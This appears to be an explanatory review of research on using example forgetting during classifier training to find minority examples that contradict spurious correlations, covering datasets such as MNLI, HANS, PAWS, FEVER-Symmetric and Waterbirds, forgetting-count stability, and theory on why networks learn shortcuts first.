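# Example forgetting as a way to find minority training examples without naming the bias in advance

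## What are minority examples, and why look for them without naming the bias?

Researchers measure example forgetting while training a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples people have already labelled. The classifier goes through the examples several times, and an example is forgotten if the classifier gets it right on one pass and wrong on a later one. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) proposed that a record of forgotten examples might identify those that go against a misleading pattern in the training data, even when nobody knows what the pattern is. The 2019 text was a preprint, and Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues (2021) published the work under the same title at a computational linguistics conference.

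### Patterns that predict the label without being the task

The best-studied case is textual entailment, also known as natural language inference. A classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, which is a good sign of entailment in the usual training data. But "The president advised the doctor" does not entail "The doctor advised the president", although the two sentences contain the same words.

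Word overlap is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in most training examples but is not part of the task. Majority examples fit the pattern, while minority examples are correctly labeled but go against it. For word overlap, the minority examples are non-entailments with many shared words and entailments with few, though the best-known tests include only pairs with high overlap.

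Minority examples can be very rare. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched a standard entailment training set of about 393,000 pairs for cases where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They found 2,158 that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 contradicting cases in the same data, presumably because they matched words differently. By either count, contradicting cases make up fewer than one pair in 500.

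Some of these exceptions are also weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a classifier could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

An example belongs to the minority only relative to some pattern, and the same sentence pair can go against one pattern and fit another. Minority examples can have a common label, such as non-entailment, which makes up two thirds of that training set. The boundary is also a choice, because overlap comes in degrees. In one analysis, Tu and colleagues counted non-entailments as minority examples when at least 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

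### Three tasks, each with a training set and a challenge set

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data drawn the same way as the training data. A classifier that relies on a spurious correlation can score well on this data because the correlation mostly holds there too. Researchers expose this reliance with a challenge set, a test set on which a known spurious correlation gives wrong answers. The forgetting work used three training sets and a matching challenge set for each.

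*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, an entailment dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. Crowd workers wrote each hypothesis in response to a given premise, and the three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) are about equally common, according to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017). McCoy and colleagues built HANS to catch classifiers that rely on word overlap. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates, and in all 30,000 pairs the hypothesis consists of words from the premise. The words may be in a new order, form an unbroken stretch of the premise (premise "The doctor near the actor danced", hypothesis "The actor danced"), or form a whole clause of it (premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran", hypothesis "The artist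 slept"). Half the pairs are labeled entailment and the rest non-entailment, so anyone scoring an MNLI classifier on HANS counts "neutral" and "contradiction" as the same answer.

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) holds over 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to say whether two questions mean the same thing. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tests that includes QQP, reports that 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and only 20% of those were not paraphrases. The PAWS dataset supplies more of these non-paraphrases, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". To build it, a program swapped words within real sentences, a language model screened out results that read badly, and five people judged each pair.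 PAWS-QQP, the part used as QQP's challenge set, has 677 pairs.

**Fact verification in FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric.** A classifier takes a claim and a piece of evidence, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. The alterations left wording in the claims that helps predict the label. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes". A classifier they trained on the claims alone reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer.

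FEVER-Symmetric removes that advantage by pairing each claim with evidence for and against it. For example, one original pair has the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and evidence that supports it. Schuster and colleagues wrote a contrary claim, that Aristotle did not visit Athens, and invented evidence to support it. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. They did this for 239 original pairs, making 956 in total. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues tested on 717 pairs, the same as the number of new pairs (three for each original), and also on a later version of the dataset. Schuster and colleagues' web page for the dataset lists 712 test pairs and 708 tuning pairs for that version.

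A coin flip scores 50% on all three challenge sets, but other crude strategies score very differently from one set to the next.

| Challenge set | Pairs | Coin flip | Following the spurious pattern | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 30,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| PAWS-QQP | 677 | 50% | 28% | 72% |
| FEVER-Symmetric, first version | 717 | 50% | 33% | 53% |

The PAWS-QQP figures follow from the share of paraphrases in the set, which *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) gives as 28.2%. The FEVER-Symmetric figures follow from how that set was built. If a classifier reads only the claim and got the original pair right, it will get one of the three new pairs right.

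BERT, the pretrained language model that most of this research used, scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS-QQP when Zhang and colleagues tested it, so it was classifying nearly every pair there as a paraphrase. A method that raises that 33% to 50% has not necessarily taught the model anything about word order, because the model can gain as much by classifying more pairs as "not a paraphrase".

### Worst-group accuracy

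Challenge sets come from a different source than the training data and may differ from it in more than the spurious correlation. HANS sentences, for example, are short and come from templates. Worst-group accuracy, a second way to measure the damage, stays closer to the original data. It is the lowest accuracy among groups of test examples that share both the same label and the same spurious feature value.

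The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background, which is either water or land. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Bird type and background together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 images.

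An ordinary image classifier trained on this data reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average stays high because Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so getting all of them wrong would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points. BERT showed a similar gap on text, averaging 82.5% on MNLI but scoring 65.7% on the worst group when they grouped the examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word.

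Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on the original dataset and on a version that corrects some wrong labels.

### Why naming the bias became a problem

Minority examples are worth finding because models seem to need them. Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailment examples by word overlap and deleted those with the most overlap first. For most models, accuracy on HANS fell to about chance. Deleting the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop. But to run the experiment, they had to know already that they should sort by overlap.

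Most methods for making models robust required someone to name the bias in advance. Some, such as group distributionally robust optimization, use group labels directly. This method, which Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds, trains a classifier to reduce its loss (its training error) on the group where that loss is highest. Every training example therefore needs a label for the background as well as for the bird.

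Other methods replace the group labels with a bias model, a deliberately weak classifier restricted to the suspected shortcut. For word overlap, *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses a bias model with hand-made features, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. For FEVER, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses a bias model that receives the claim without the evidence. If such a model gives the correct label a high probability, the shortcut alone is enough to solve the example.

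The simplest way to use that probability, *b*, is to multiply the example's loss by 1 − *b* when training the main model, the one meant to be robust. Among pairs with full overlap, an entailment might have *b* = 0.9 and keep a tenth of its weight, while a non-entailment might have *b* = 0.1 and keep nine tenths. In a variant called product of experts, the main model trains in combination with the bias model, so repeating what the bias model already supplies does little to lower the loss.

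Both approaches weaken the signal from examples that fit the pattern, which tends to lower in-distribution accuracy. Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularization as a remedy. It keeps every example but trains the model to be less certain on the suspicious ones. A teacher model of the same design first produces a probability *p* for each label. The main model then trains towards probabilities proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 − *b*. When *b* is 0, these targets equal the teacher's probabilities, and as *b* approaches 1, all labels become equally likely. This method later became the main comparison for forgetting.

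None of these methods works on a bias that nobody has noticed, because there is no feature to give the bias model and no column to sort by. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych's second paper of 2020, *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, makes this case. Known biases range from single words to elaborate stylistic patterns, and researchers found them through intuition and close study of one dataset at a time. New datasets appear faster than anyone can study them this way, and they very likely contain biases of their own.

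Correcting only a known bias may also make a model worse on other data. In the same paper, a model corrected for word overlap improved by more than a point on two other entailment datasets and got worse by about half a point on two more. Drops that small are weak evidence of harm, but the mixed results suggest that correcting one named bias does not necessarily make a model robust in general.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues look for minority examples without first naming the bias. Their candidates are the examples that a classifier gets right and later gets wrong during training, or never gets right. The evaluation still depends on known biases, because researchers wrote the test pairs in HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric to break patterns they had already noticed. Good scores on these datasets show that a method can recover known biases, but its success with unnoticed ones can only be inferred.

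## How is forgetting counted, and how stable is the count?

Neural networks that learn one task and then another tend to lose the ability to do the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) asked whether something similar happens to individual examples while a network learns a single task. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. They worked with images, and later research on text used their count with one change.

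### The definition and the algorithm

Each training step changes a network's weights to lower the loss on a mini-batch, a small random group of training examples. Let acc(*i*, *t*) be 1 if the network's top-scoring label for example *i* is correct after *t* steps, and 0 otherwise. A learning event is a change in acc from 0 to 1 between one step and the next, and a forgetting event is a change from 1 to 0. An example is unforgettable if the network gets it right at some step and at every later step.

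Applying this definition literally would mean running the network on the whole training set after every step, which is far too expensive. Toneva and colleagues check an example only when it comes up in a mini-batch. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Give every example a stored correctness of 0 and a forgetting count of 0.
2. Draw a mini-batch.
3. For each example in the mini-batch, compute whether the network now gets it right.
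4. If the stored correctness is 1 and the new one is 0, add 1 to that example's count.
5. Replace the stored correctness with the new one.
6. Update the network's weights on the mini-batch, and go back to line 2 until training ends.

Every stored value starts at 0, so the first check of an example can never count as forgetting. Each check comes before the network updates on that example, so it measures whether the network still gets the example right after all the updates on other examples since it last trained on this one.

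The count is a lower bound on the true number of forgetting events. If the network classified an example correctly at one check and incorrectly at the next, it must have forgotten the example at least once in between. But if it forgot and relearned the example between two checks, the algorithm misses the event, and if it forgot the example twice between them, the algorithm counts at most one event.

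Toneva and colleagues then sort the examples by their counts, breaking ties at random. Never-learned examples are the hardest of all, but their count is 0, the same as for an example that the network got right from start to finish. For sorting, the researchers therefore treat them as forgotten an infinite number of times. *Data Pruning* (2026), on choosing which training data to discard, describes the score with the same convention.

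### What five checks can record

For their text experiments, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained small tracking models (models whose training is watched) for five epochs, or passes over the training data, and checked every example after each epoch. This gives each example a five-digit record. The records below are invented.

| Record | Forgetting events | Status in Toneva and colleagues | Status in Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues |
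|---|---|---|---|
| 01111 | 0 | unforgettable | not forgettable |
| 00001 | 0 | unforgettable | not forgettable |
| 01011 | 1 | forgettable | forgettable |
| 11110 | 1 | forgettable | forgettable |
| 10101 | 2 | forgettable | forgettable |
| 00000 | 0 | never learned, ranked as most forgotten | forgettable |

The last row shows how the definition of a forgettable example changed. Toneva and colleagues call an example forgettable if the network forgot it at least once, and they handle never-learned examples separately. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues put both kinds into one forgettable set. The change affects many examples, because most of the examples in that combined set were either never learned or forgotten only once.

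Under the wider definition, the forgettable set includes every example the tracking model gets wrong at the last check, because the model either got it right earlier and then forgot it or never got it right. The training record therefore adds to a list of final errors only the examples that the model forgot but had relearned by the last check, such as 01011 and 10101.

Five checks also give a coarse count. A forgetting event takes two checks, a right one and then a wrong one, so five checks allow at most two events. Of the 32 possible records, 20 contain one forgetting event, six contain two and six contain none (the never-learned record and five unforgettable ones). With 200 checks, as in a 200-epoch run on images, the maximum is 100 events, and ranking examples by their counts makes sense. With five, the record shows little more than whether an example was forgotten. An example with the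 record 00001 counts as unforgettable even though it was never checked again after the model learned it.

More frequent checks find more forgetting. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, counted forgetting events in a small version of BERT as it trained on SNLI, another entailment dataset. Because BERT is pretrained, it needs only fine-tuning, a short further round of training on the task. It learned the task so fast that checking each example once per appearance left too many counts at zero. They therefore checked the whole training set every 50 steps during the first two epochs and averaged over three runs. When they checked every 500 steps instead, about 26% more examples had a count of zero. The small tracking models of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues presumably learn more slowly than BERT, so infrequent checks may miss less forgetting,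 but some of their "unforgettable" examples were probably forgotten and relearned between checks.

### Does the count describe the example or the training run?

Two training runs on the same data can differ because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed fixes both. If the forgetting count depended mostly on the seed, it would be useless for finding minority examples.

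Toneva and colleagues repeated their runs with five seeds on three image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits. Permuted MNIST has the same digits with the pixels rearranged in one fixed way, which destroys local shapes and makes the task harder. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small color photographs in ten classes. The share of training examples that were unforgettable in all five runs was 91.7% for MNIST, 75.3% for permuted MNIST and 31.3% for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many images in each, 7.62% were unforgettable.

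Across ten runs with different seeds, the correlation between the forgetting counts from two runs averaged 0.892. Splitting the runs into two sets of five and adding up the counts within each set gave totals with a correlation of 0.976. We would expect this value if each run adds independent noise to a stable underlying value. If *r* is the correlation between single runs, the standard formula for the correlation between five-run totals is 5*r*/(1 + 4*r*), and *r* = 0.892 gives 0.976. Adding up counts over several runs of the tracking model therefore looks like a simple way to reduce the noise.

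They also estimated how much forgetting random weight changes would cause. Before training, they copied the network. At every step, they shuffled the weight changes computed for the real network and applied them to the copy, which gave the changes realistic sizes but no useful direction. The copy forgot no example more than twice, and it forgot most examples less than once on average over five seeds. Random drift alone therefore cannot explain high counts. The control is less informative about noise in a normally trained network, though, because a copy that learns very little has little to forget.

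The forgetting count correlates moderately with another sign of difficulty, how late the network first gets an example right (rank correlation 0.56). Examples learned late tend to be forgotten more often, but many forgettable images were first learned within three or four presentations, as were many unforgettable ones.

The second sign is how wrong the network is when it forgets. The margin of a prediction is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, and it is negative whenever the prediction is wrong. Toneva and colleagues averaged the margin over all the forgetting events of each example. This average had a rank correlation of −0.74 with the number of events. When the network forgets an example with a high count, it therefore tends to be wrong by a lot, so these examples are not just borderline cases that flicker between right and wrong.

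The ranking of examples also settles well before training ends. On CIFAR-10 it was very stable after 75 of the 200 epochs, and after 25 epochs it already correlated well with the final ranking. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, found that forgetting counts from the first few epochs were enough to identify many images that training can do without. This suggests that a short record may be enough, but Paul et al. averaged every score over ten runs.

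### Later tests of stability

Later studies found more noise. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed several difficulty scores for each image, including the forgetting count. The scores varied a lot from run to run, and generally more for hard images than for easy ones. They then averaged scores over five runs, split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, and did the same with five other runs. Depending on the score, 5% to 20% of the images changed halves between the two splits.

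That is compatible with the high correlations in the 2018 work. If two scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.976, about 7% of examples will still fall in the top half on one score and the bottom half on the other. Forgetting counts do not follow a bell curve, so the comparison is rough, but a ranking can be reliable overall and still misplace many examples near a cutoff, such as the one between zero and one forgetting events that defines a forgettable set.

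The lowest reported stability is from fine-tuning, which is also how researchers usually train BERT on a task. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image networks on a set of retinal scans and a set of bird photographs, with ten seeds for each combination. Forgetting counts from two runs had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.56. They say earlier work had not tested stability between runs, but Toneva and colleagues had tested it across seeds.

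Differences in method explain part of the gap between 0.89 and 0.37. The older figure is an ordinary correlation, which examples with very high counts can dominate. In the newer tests, more than half the images in every combination were never forgotten once learned, so the rankings depended on small differences in counts, and the runs were much shorter than 200 epochs. But the text experiments also have short runs with few forgetting events. By the averaging formula, a score with a single-run correlation of 0.56 must be averaged over about seven runs to reach 0.9, and one with 0.37 over about 15.

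Daga and Ramu also recorded the epoch at which the network first got each image right. This epoch was more reproducible than the forgetting count in all four combinations, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.72. In short runs, the time at which a model learns an example may therefore be a steadier signal than whether it later forgets it.

### Does the count carry over to another network?

Forgetting counts from a small network that trains quickly are much more useful if they also apply to other networks. Toneva and colleagues compared a simple four-layer network with ResNet18, the much deeper network they used for their main CIFAR-10 results, and found that the two sets of unforgettable images matched reasonably well. They also used ResNet18's ranking to choose training data for WideResNet, a larger network that took eight hours to train, compared with two for ResNet18. WideResNet came close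 to its best performance with 30% of the images removed.

This transfer is partial. Kwok and colleagues found that the difficulty of many images varies with the type of network by more than chance would explain. Daga and Ramu fitted a forgetting rate for each image and compared the rates between runs. On the retinal scans, the rank correlation was 0.45 or 0.59 between two runs of the same network, depending on the network, and 0.30 between runs of different networks. On the birds, it was 0.44 or 0.37 for the same network and 0.19 for different ones.

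On text, the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the type of network. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained models to find names of people, places and organizations in news text. A bi-LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence in both directions, forgot 71% of the training examples at least once. BERT forgot 3%, or 10% without its prior training on text. Some of this gap may come from the length of training, since the bi-LSTM ran for 100 epochs and each epoch is another chance to forget. But the difference between the two versions of BERT suggests that prior training also matters.

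Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues saw the same tendency on MNLI. The forgettable set had 63,390 pairs (16%) for a bag-of-words model, 46,740 (12%) for a bi-LSTM and 17,748 (under 5%) for BERT. The bag-of-words model ignores word order. Whether an example counts as forgettable depends on the tracking model and the length of training, as well as on the dataset. The different sizes do not prove that the models disagree about which examples are hard, because a stronger model could forget a subset of what a weaker one forgets.

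### Training without the unforgettable examples

A network may not need to see an example so often, or at all, if it never forgets that example after learning it. Toneva and colleagues tested this by removing examples in order of their forgetting counts, lowest first, and training a network from scratch on the rest. On CIFAR-10, they could remove 30% of the images without hurting test accuracy, and 35% with a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed images at random.

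Up to 50% of permuted MNIST could be removed, well below the 75.3% of its examples that are unforgettable. For MNIST, the figures are 80% and 91.7%. Many unforgettable examples are therefore still needed, since a network trained without any easy 7s cannot be expected to learn what a typical 7 looks like.

In another version of the test, the researchers removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the ranking. For most of the range, removing images with higher counts hurt the network's performance more. The trend reversed at the very top, where some of the most forgotten images seemed to make the network worse. These may be outliers or mislabeled images. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some images, those images rose to the top of the ranking.

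Training on forgettable images also seems to help a network retain what it learned from unforgettable ones. Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, and trained a network on the two groups in turn, 20 epochs at a time. Accuracy on the unforgettable group barely fell while the network trained on the forgettable group. Accuracy on the forgettable group dropped sharply when the network trained on the other group, and by more than it did with two random groups.

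They explain these results by comparing forgettable examples to support vectors. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine its position, so deleting all the others would leave it unchanged. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a linear network trained by gradient descent ends up with the same boundary when the classes can be separated perfectly. If deep networks behave similarly, a minority of the examples would determine the boundary, and a high forgetting count would be a sign that an example belongs to that minority.

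This is an analogy, as the networks in these experiments are not linear. It fits a common variant of the support vector machine better than the basic version. Often-forgotten images tend to be wrong by a wide margin, but in the basic version every support vector is on the correct side of the boundary. The variant tolerates some errors, and its support vectors include the misclassified examples.

The removal result holds only partly for text. Anand and colleagues removed 45% of SNLI, favoring the least forgotten pairs for removal, and their small BERT scored 84.58%, compared with 85.52% on all the data. Removing pairs at random gave a worse result. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that training only on the forgettable text examples works badly, which is one reason they train on the full data first.

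A few CIFAR-10 images suggest a link between forgetting and spurious correlations. The unforgettable images include a plane against a clear sky, which a network could learn from the background alone, and the most forgotten include a truck on a brown background. Toneva and colleagues did not measure backgrounds or any other spurious feature, so the only evidence here for a link to minority examples is these few pictures.

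## Why would a model learn minority examples late, or lose them again?

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Spurious correlations are often simple. A network can measure word overlap just by matching words across two sentences, but it also has to represent who advised whom to recognize that "The doctor advised the president" doesn't follow from "The president advised the doctor". A network that learns overlap first will get the minority examples wrong until it learns a better rule.

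### How the majority sets the direction of training

Suppose 100 training pairs have high overlap, and 90 of them are entailments. For simplicity, assume two labels, with the classifier initially giving each a probability of 50%. In a training step, each pair pushes the weight on overlap up or down in proportion to the classifier's error on that pair, which is 1 minus the probability it gives the correct label. The 90 entailments push the weight up by 0.5 each and the ten non-entailments push it down by 0.5 each, for a net upward push of 40. The weight rises, and the classifier now gets the ten minority pairs wrong.

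The net push on the weight shrinks as the classifier improves on the majority. If overlap is the only feature, its weight stops changing when the classifier gives entailment a probability of 90%. Each majority pair then pushes the weight up by 0.1 and each minority pair pushes it down by 0.9, so the two totals cancel while all ten minority pairs are still misclassified.

To get the minority examples right, the classifier needs a second feature, such as word order, that agrees with the label in every pair. All 100 pairs push the weight on that feature in the right direction, but their total push has fallen from 50 at the start to 18 because the classifier already does well on most of them. The shortcut therefore slows the learning of the second feature.

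The same arithmetic suggests how a classifier could learn an example and then forget it. At the balance point, an update on one minority pair moves the overlap weight nine times as far as an update on one majority pair, which may be enough to correct the prediction for that minority pair. The majority pairs that come next move the weight back.

### What happened when researchers fine-tuned BERT

Tu and colleagues measured the delay on real data by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for up to 20 epochs and tracking the minority examples (non-entailments with at least 80% overlap) separately. The training loss on these examples took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On held-out pairs, accuracy on minority examples leveled off around epoch 10, compared with around epoch 5 for all pairs. The longer training also helped on HANS, where BERT reached 62.5%, compared with the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues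 had reported.

BERT's late gains extended to held-out pairs, so it was not just memorizing individual exceptions. Results may differ on other datasets. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that on Waterbirds, networks often classify minority training examples correctly but do poorly on minority test examples.

When Tu and colleagues deleted high-overlap non-entailments from the training data, HANS scores fell to about chance, which suggests that the late-learned examples matter. But they deleted 6.4% of the data, or about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 non-entailments with complete overlap. The models may therefore have been relying on many pairs that contradict the pattern only partly. A later removal test also provides evidence against the importance of the late-learned examples.

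How late a model learns the exceptions depends on how hard they are. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy. With the same number of PAWS-QQP pairs (11,990), accuracy rose only slowly toward about 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and their grammar is more complex. QQP also contains only 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions use exactly the same words.

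The learning curves could also reflect difficulty. If natural minority examples are harder than other examples, the model would learn them late even without a spurious correlation. Utama and colleagues addressed this in their 2020 paper on unknown biases by planting an artificial cue. They added a digit that stood for one of the three labels to 30% of the MNLI hypotheses. The digit matched the correct label in 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of those pairs, depending on the version. They then tested BERT on pairs that all had the right digit and on pairs that all had a wrong one.

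Within the first 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on the test set where the digit matched the label and fell to almost 0% on the one where it didn't. Guessing would score about 33%, so BERT was following the digit. The effect was clearer when the digit was more reliable. Since the two test sets differed only in the digit, the difficulty of the sentences cannot explain the gap. But a single digit is easier to learn than word overlap, so the experiment is better evidence of the order in which a model learns than of how fast it learns. Utama and colleagues then based a training method on this early reliance.

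*Less Learn Shortcut* (2022), by Du, Yan and colleagues, found a similar result with naturally occurring cues in a Chinese dataset of question pairs. The paper counted a word as a cue if it appeared with one label at least 80% of the time, and 41% of the training pairs contained at least one such word. Loss fell faster on these pairs than on pairs without a cue. However, some pairs with a cue have a label that goes against it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the minority examples.

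### A condition for the early split

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, worked out when the majority and the minority should move in opposite directions. Their theorem, which they use to motivate a method for selecting training data, is about a task with two labels. Let *s* be the strength of the spurious feature, *c* the strength of the core feature (the one that really determines the label), and *m* the share of training examples in the majority. The condition is

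*s*(2*m* − 1) > *c*.

The factor 2*m* − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share, so it is 0 when the two groups are equally large and 1 when there are no exceptions. Multiplying it by *s* gives the net push from the spurious feature, as in the example with 100 pairs.

An example's margin is positive when the network classifies it correctly. Before training, the margin averages zero over random starting weights. At a margin of zero, each label has a probability of 50% and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the condition holds, then for some time after training starts, the expected margin is positive for majority examples, which corresponds to a loss below log 2, and negative for minority examples, which corresponds to a loss above log 2.

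The proof gives the initial speeds too. The majority margin starts to change at a rate of half of *c* + *s*(2*m* − 1), and the minority margin at half of *c* − *s*(2*m* − 1). Here is the calculation for *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.6:

| | Majority share 95% | Majority share 75% |
|---|---|---|
| *s*(2*m* − 1) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Greater than *c* = 0.6? | yes | no |
| Initial speed of majority margin | +0.75 | +0.55 |
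| Initial speed of minority margin | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| Minority loss just after the start | above log 2 | below log 2 |

With these strengths, the switch happens at a majority share of 80%. Below that, the model improves on the minority examples from the beginning, but the improvement can be very slow. At 75%, their margin initially grows one eleventh as fast as the majority's.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Each input has a core part and a spurious part, and separate sets of weights process them before the network adds the results. This separation is reasonable for a bird pasted onto a background, but in an entailment pair the same words determine both the overlap and the meaning. The proof also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is so wide that a training step on one example affects the output for another in the same way throughout training.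 The theorem also gives no minimum for how long the split lasts.

Fazla and Hashemi leave the definition of strength open, so nobody can calculate in advance whether MNLI meets the condition. They tested the condition on a toy dataset with a linear model, and the peak loss on minority examples changed as predicted. As they describe the setup, the strengths multiply the inputs, so they should appear squared in the condition. I therefore take the result as support for the general trade-off more than for the exact formula.

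The theorem also extends to examples whose features vary in strength. A minority example with a strong core feature and a weak spurious one can then improve from the start, even while other minority examples get worse. In the same paper, an image network trained on Waterbirds learned in the predicted order. For landbirds on land, its output for the background alone settled much sooner than its output for the bird alone.

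### How long the delay can last

Other recent theory drops the kernel assumption. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed a two-layer network in which all the weights change during training. The correct label depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third, spurious input matches the label in the majority of examples but not in the minority. They proved that the network learns the spurious input first, and exponentially fast. When minority examples are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the spurious input were absent.

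The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. Once the spurious feature has settled, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is 0.40 for a share of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. In this model the network eventually learns the exceptions, but it takes a very long time when they are rare.

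Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) measured such a delay on images in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They trained a network on the majority alone until it settled, then continued training on all the data, about 3% of which belonged to the minority. The network took 469 epochs on average to reach the new solution, although its weights ended up only 0.6% away from the majority-only solution. The two solutions are so close together that the gradients between them are tiny.

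Simplicity may not be what makes a model learn a shortcut first. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) studied a linear classifier for which the spurious and core features are equally simple. It still learned the spurious feature first, because that feature varied much more across the data. In one of their examples, the shortcut alone classifies 90% of the data correctly, and by their formulas the classifier learns it about 160 times as fast as the correct rule. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) similarly finds that shortcuts predict the label less well than core features but are more "available" to the network. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks just favor frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns happen to be simple.

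Which of these explanations is right matters little for finding minority examples, as long as networks learn the shortcut first. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) dispute that they always do. They built artificial tasks in which the shortcut and the intended feature both consist of easy parts that lead up to harder ones, and networks learned the two features at the same time. They list the forgetting method of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues among those that depend on a clean separation between the two features, and show that such methods can fail completely without it.

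Most of this theory is about plain gradient descent, but Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found Adam more resistant to simplicity bias, so the theory could overstate how late BERT learns minority examples.

### Evidence that networks lose what they have learned

Late learning can put a minority example in the forgettable set even if the model never forgets it. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues include never-learned examples in the set, so if training stops after epoch 5, the set includes an example that the tracking model would first have classified correctly in epoch 8, but not one that it learned in epoch 4 and still classified correctly in epoch 5. Late learning doesn't show that networks also forget minority examples they have learned, and Toneva and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between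 late learning and forgetting.

Fazla and Hashemi's theorem does imply that a network can lose some minority examples early in training. Its starting outputs are random, so it classifies some of these examples correctly by chance, and the early drop in their margins can make those predictions wrong. Rare classes show a similar pattern. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes an initial drop in performance on the minority class, and *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports minority-class accuracy falling to 0% in the early epochs before it recovers. However, the network had not learned the examples it classified correctly by chance, and a tracking model checked only at the end of each epoch may be past this stage by the first check.

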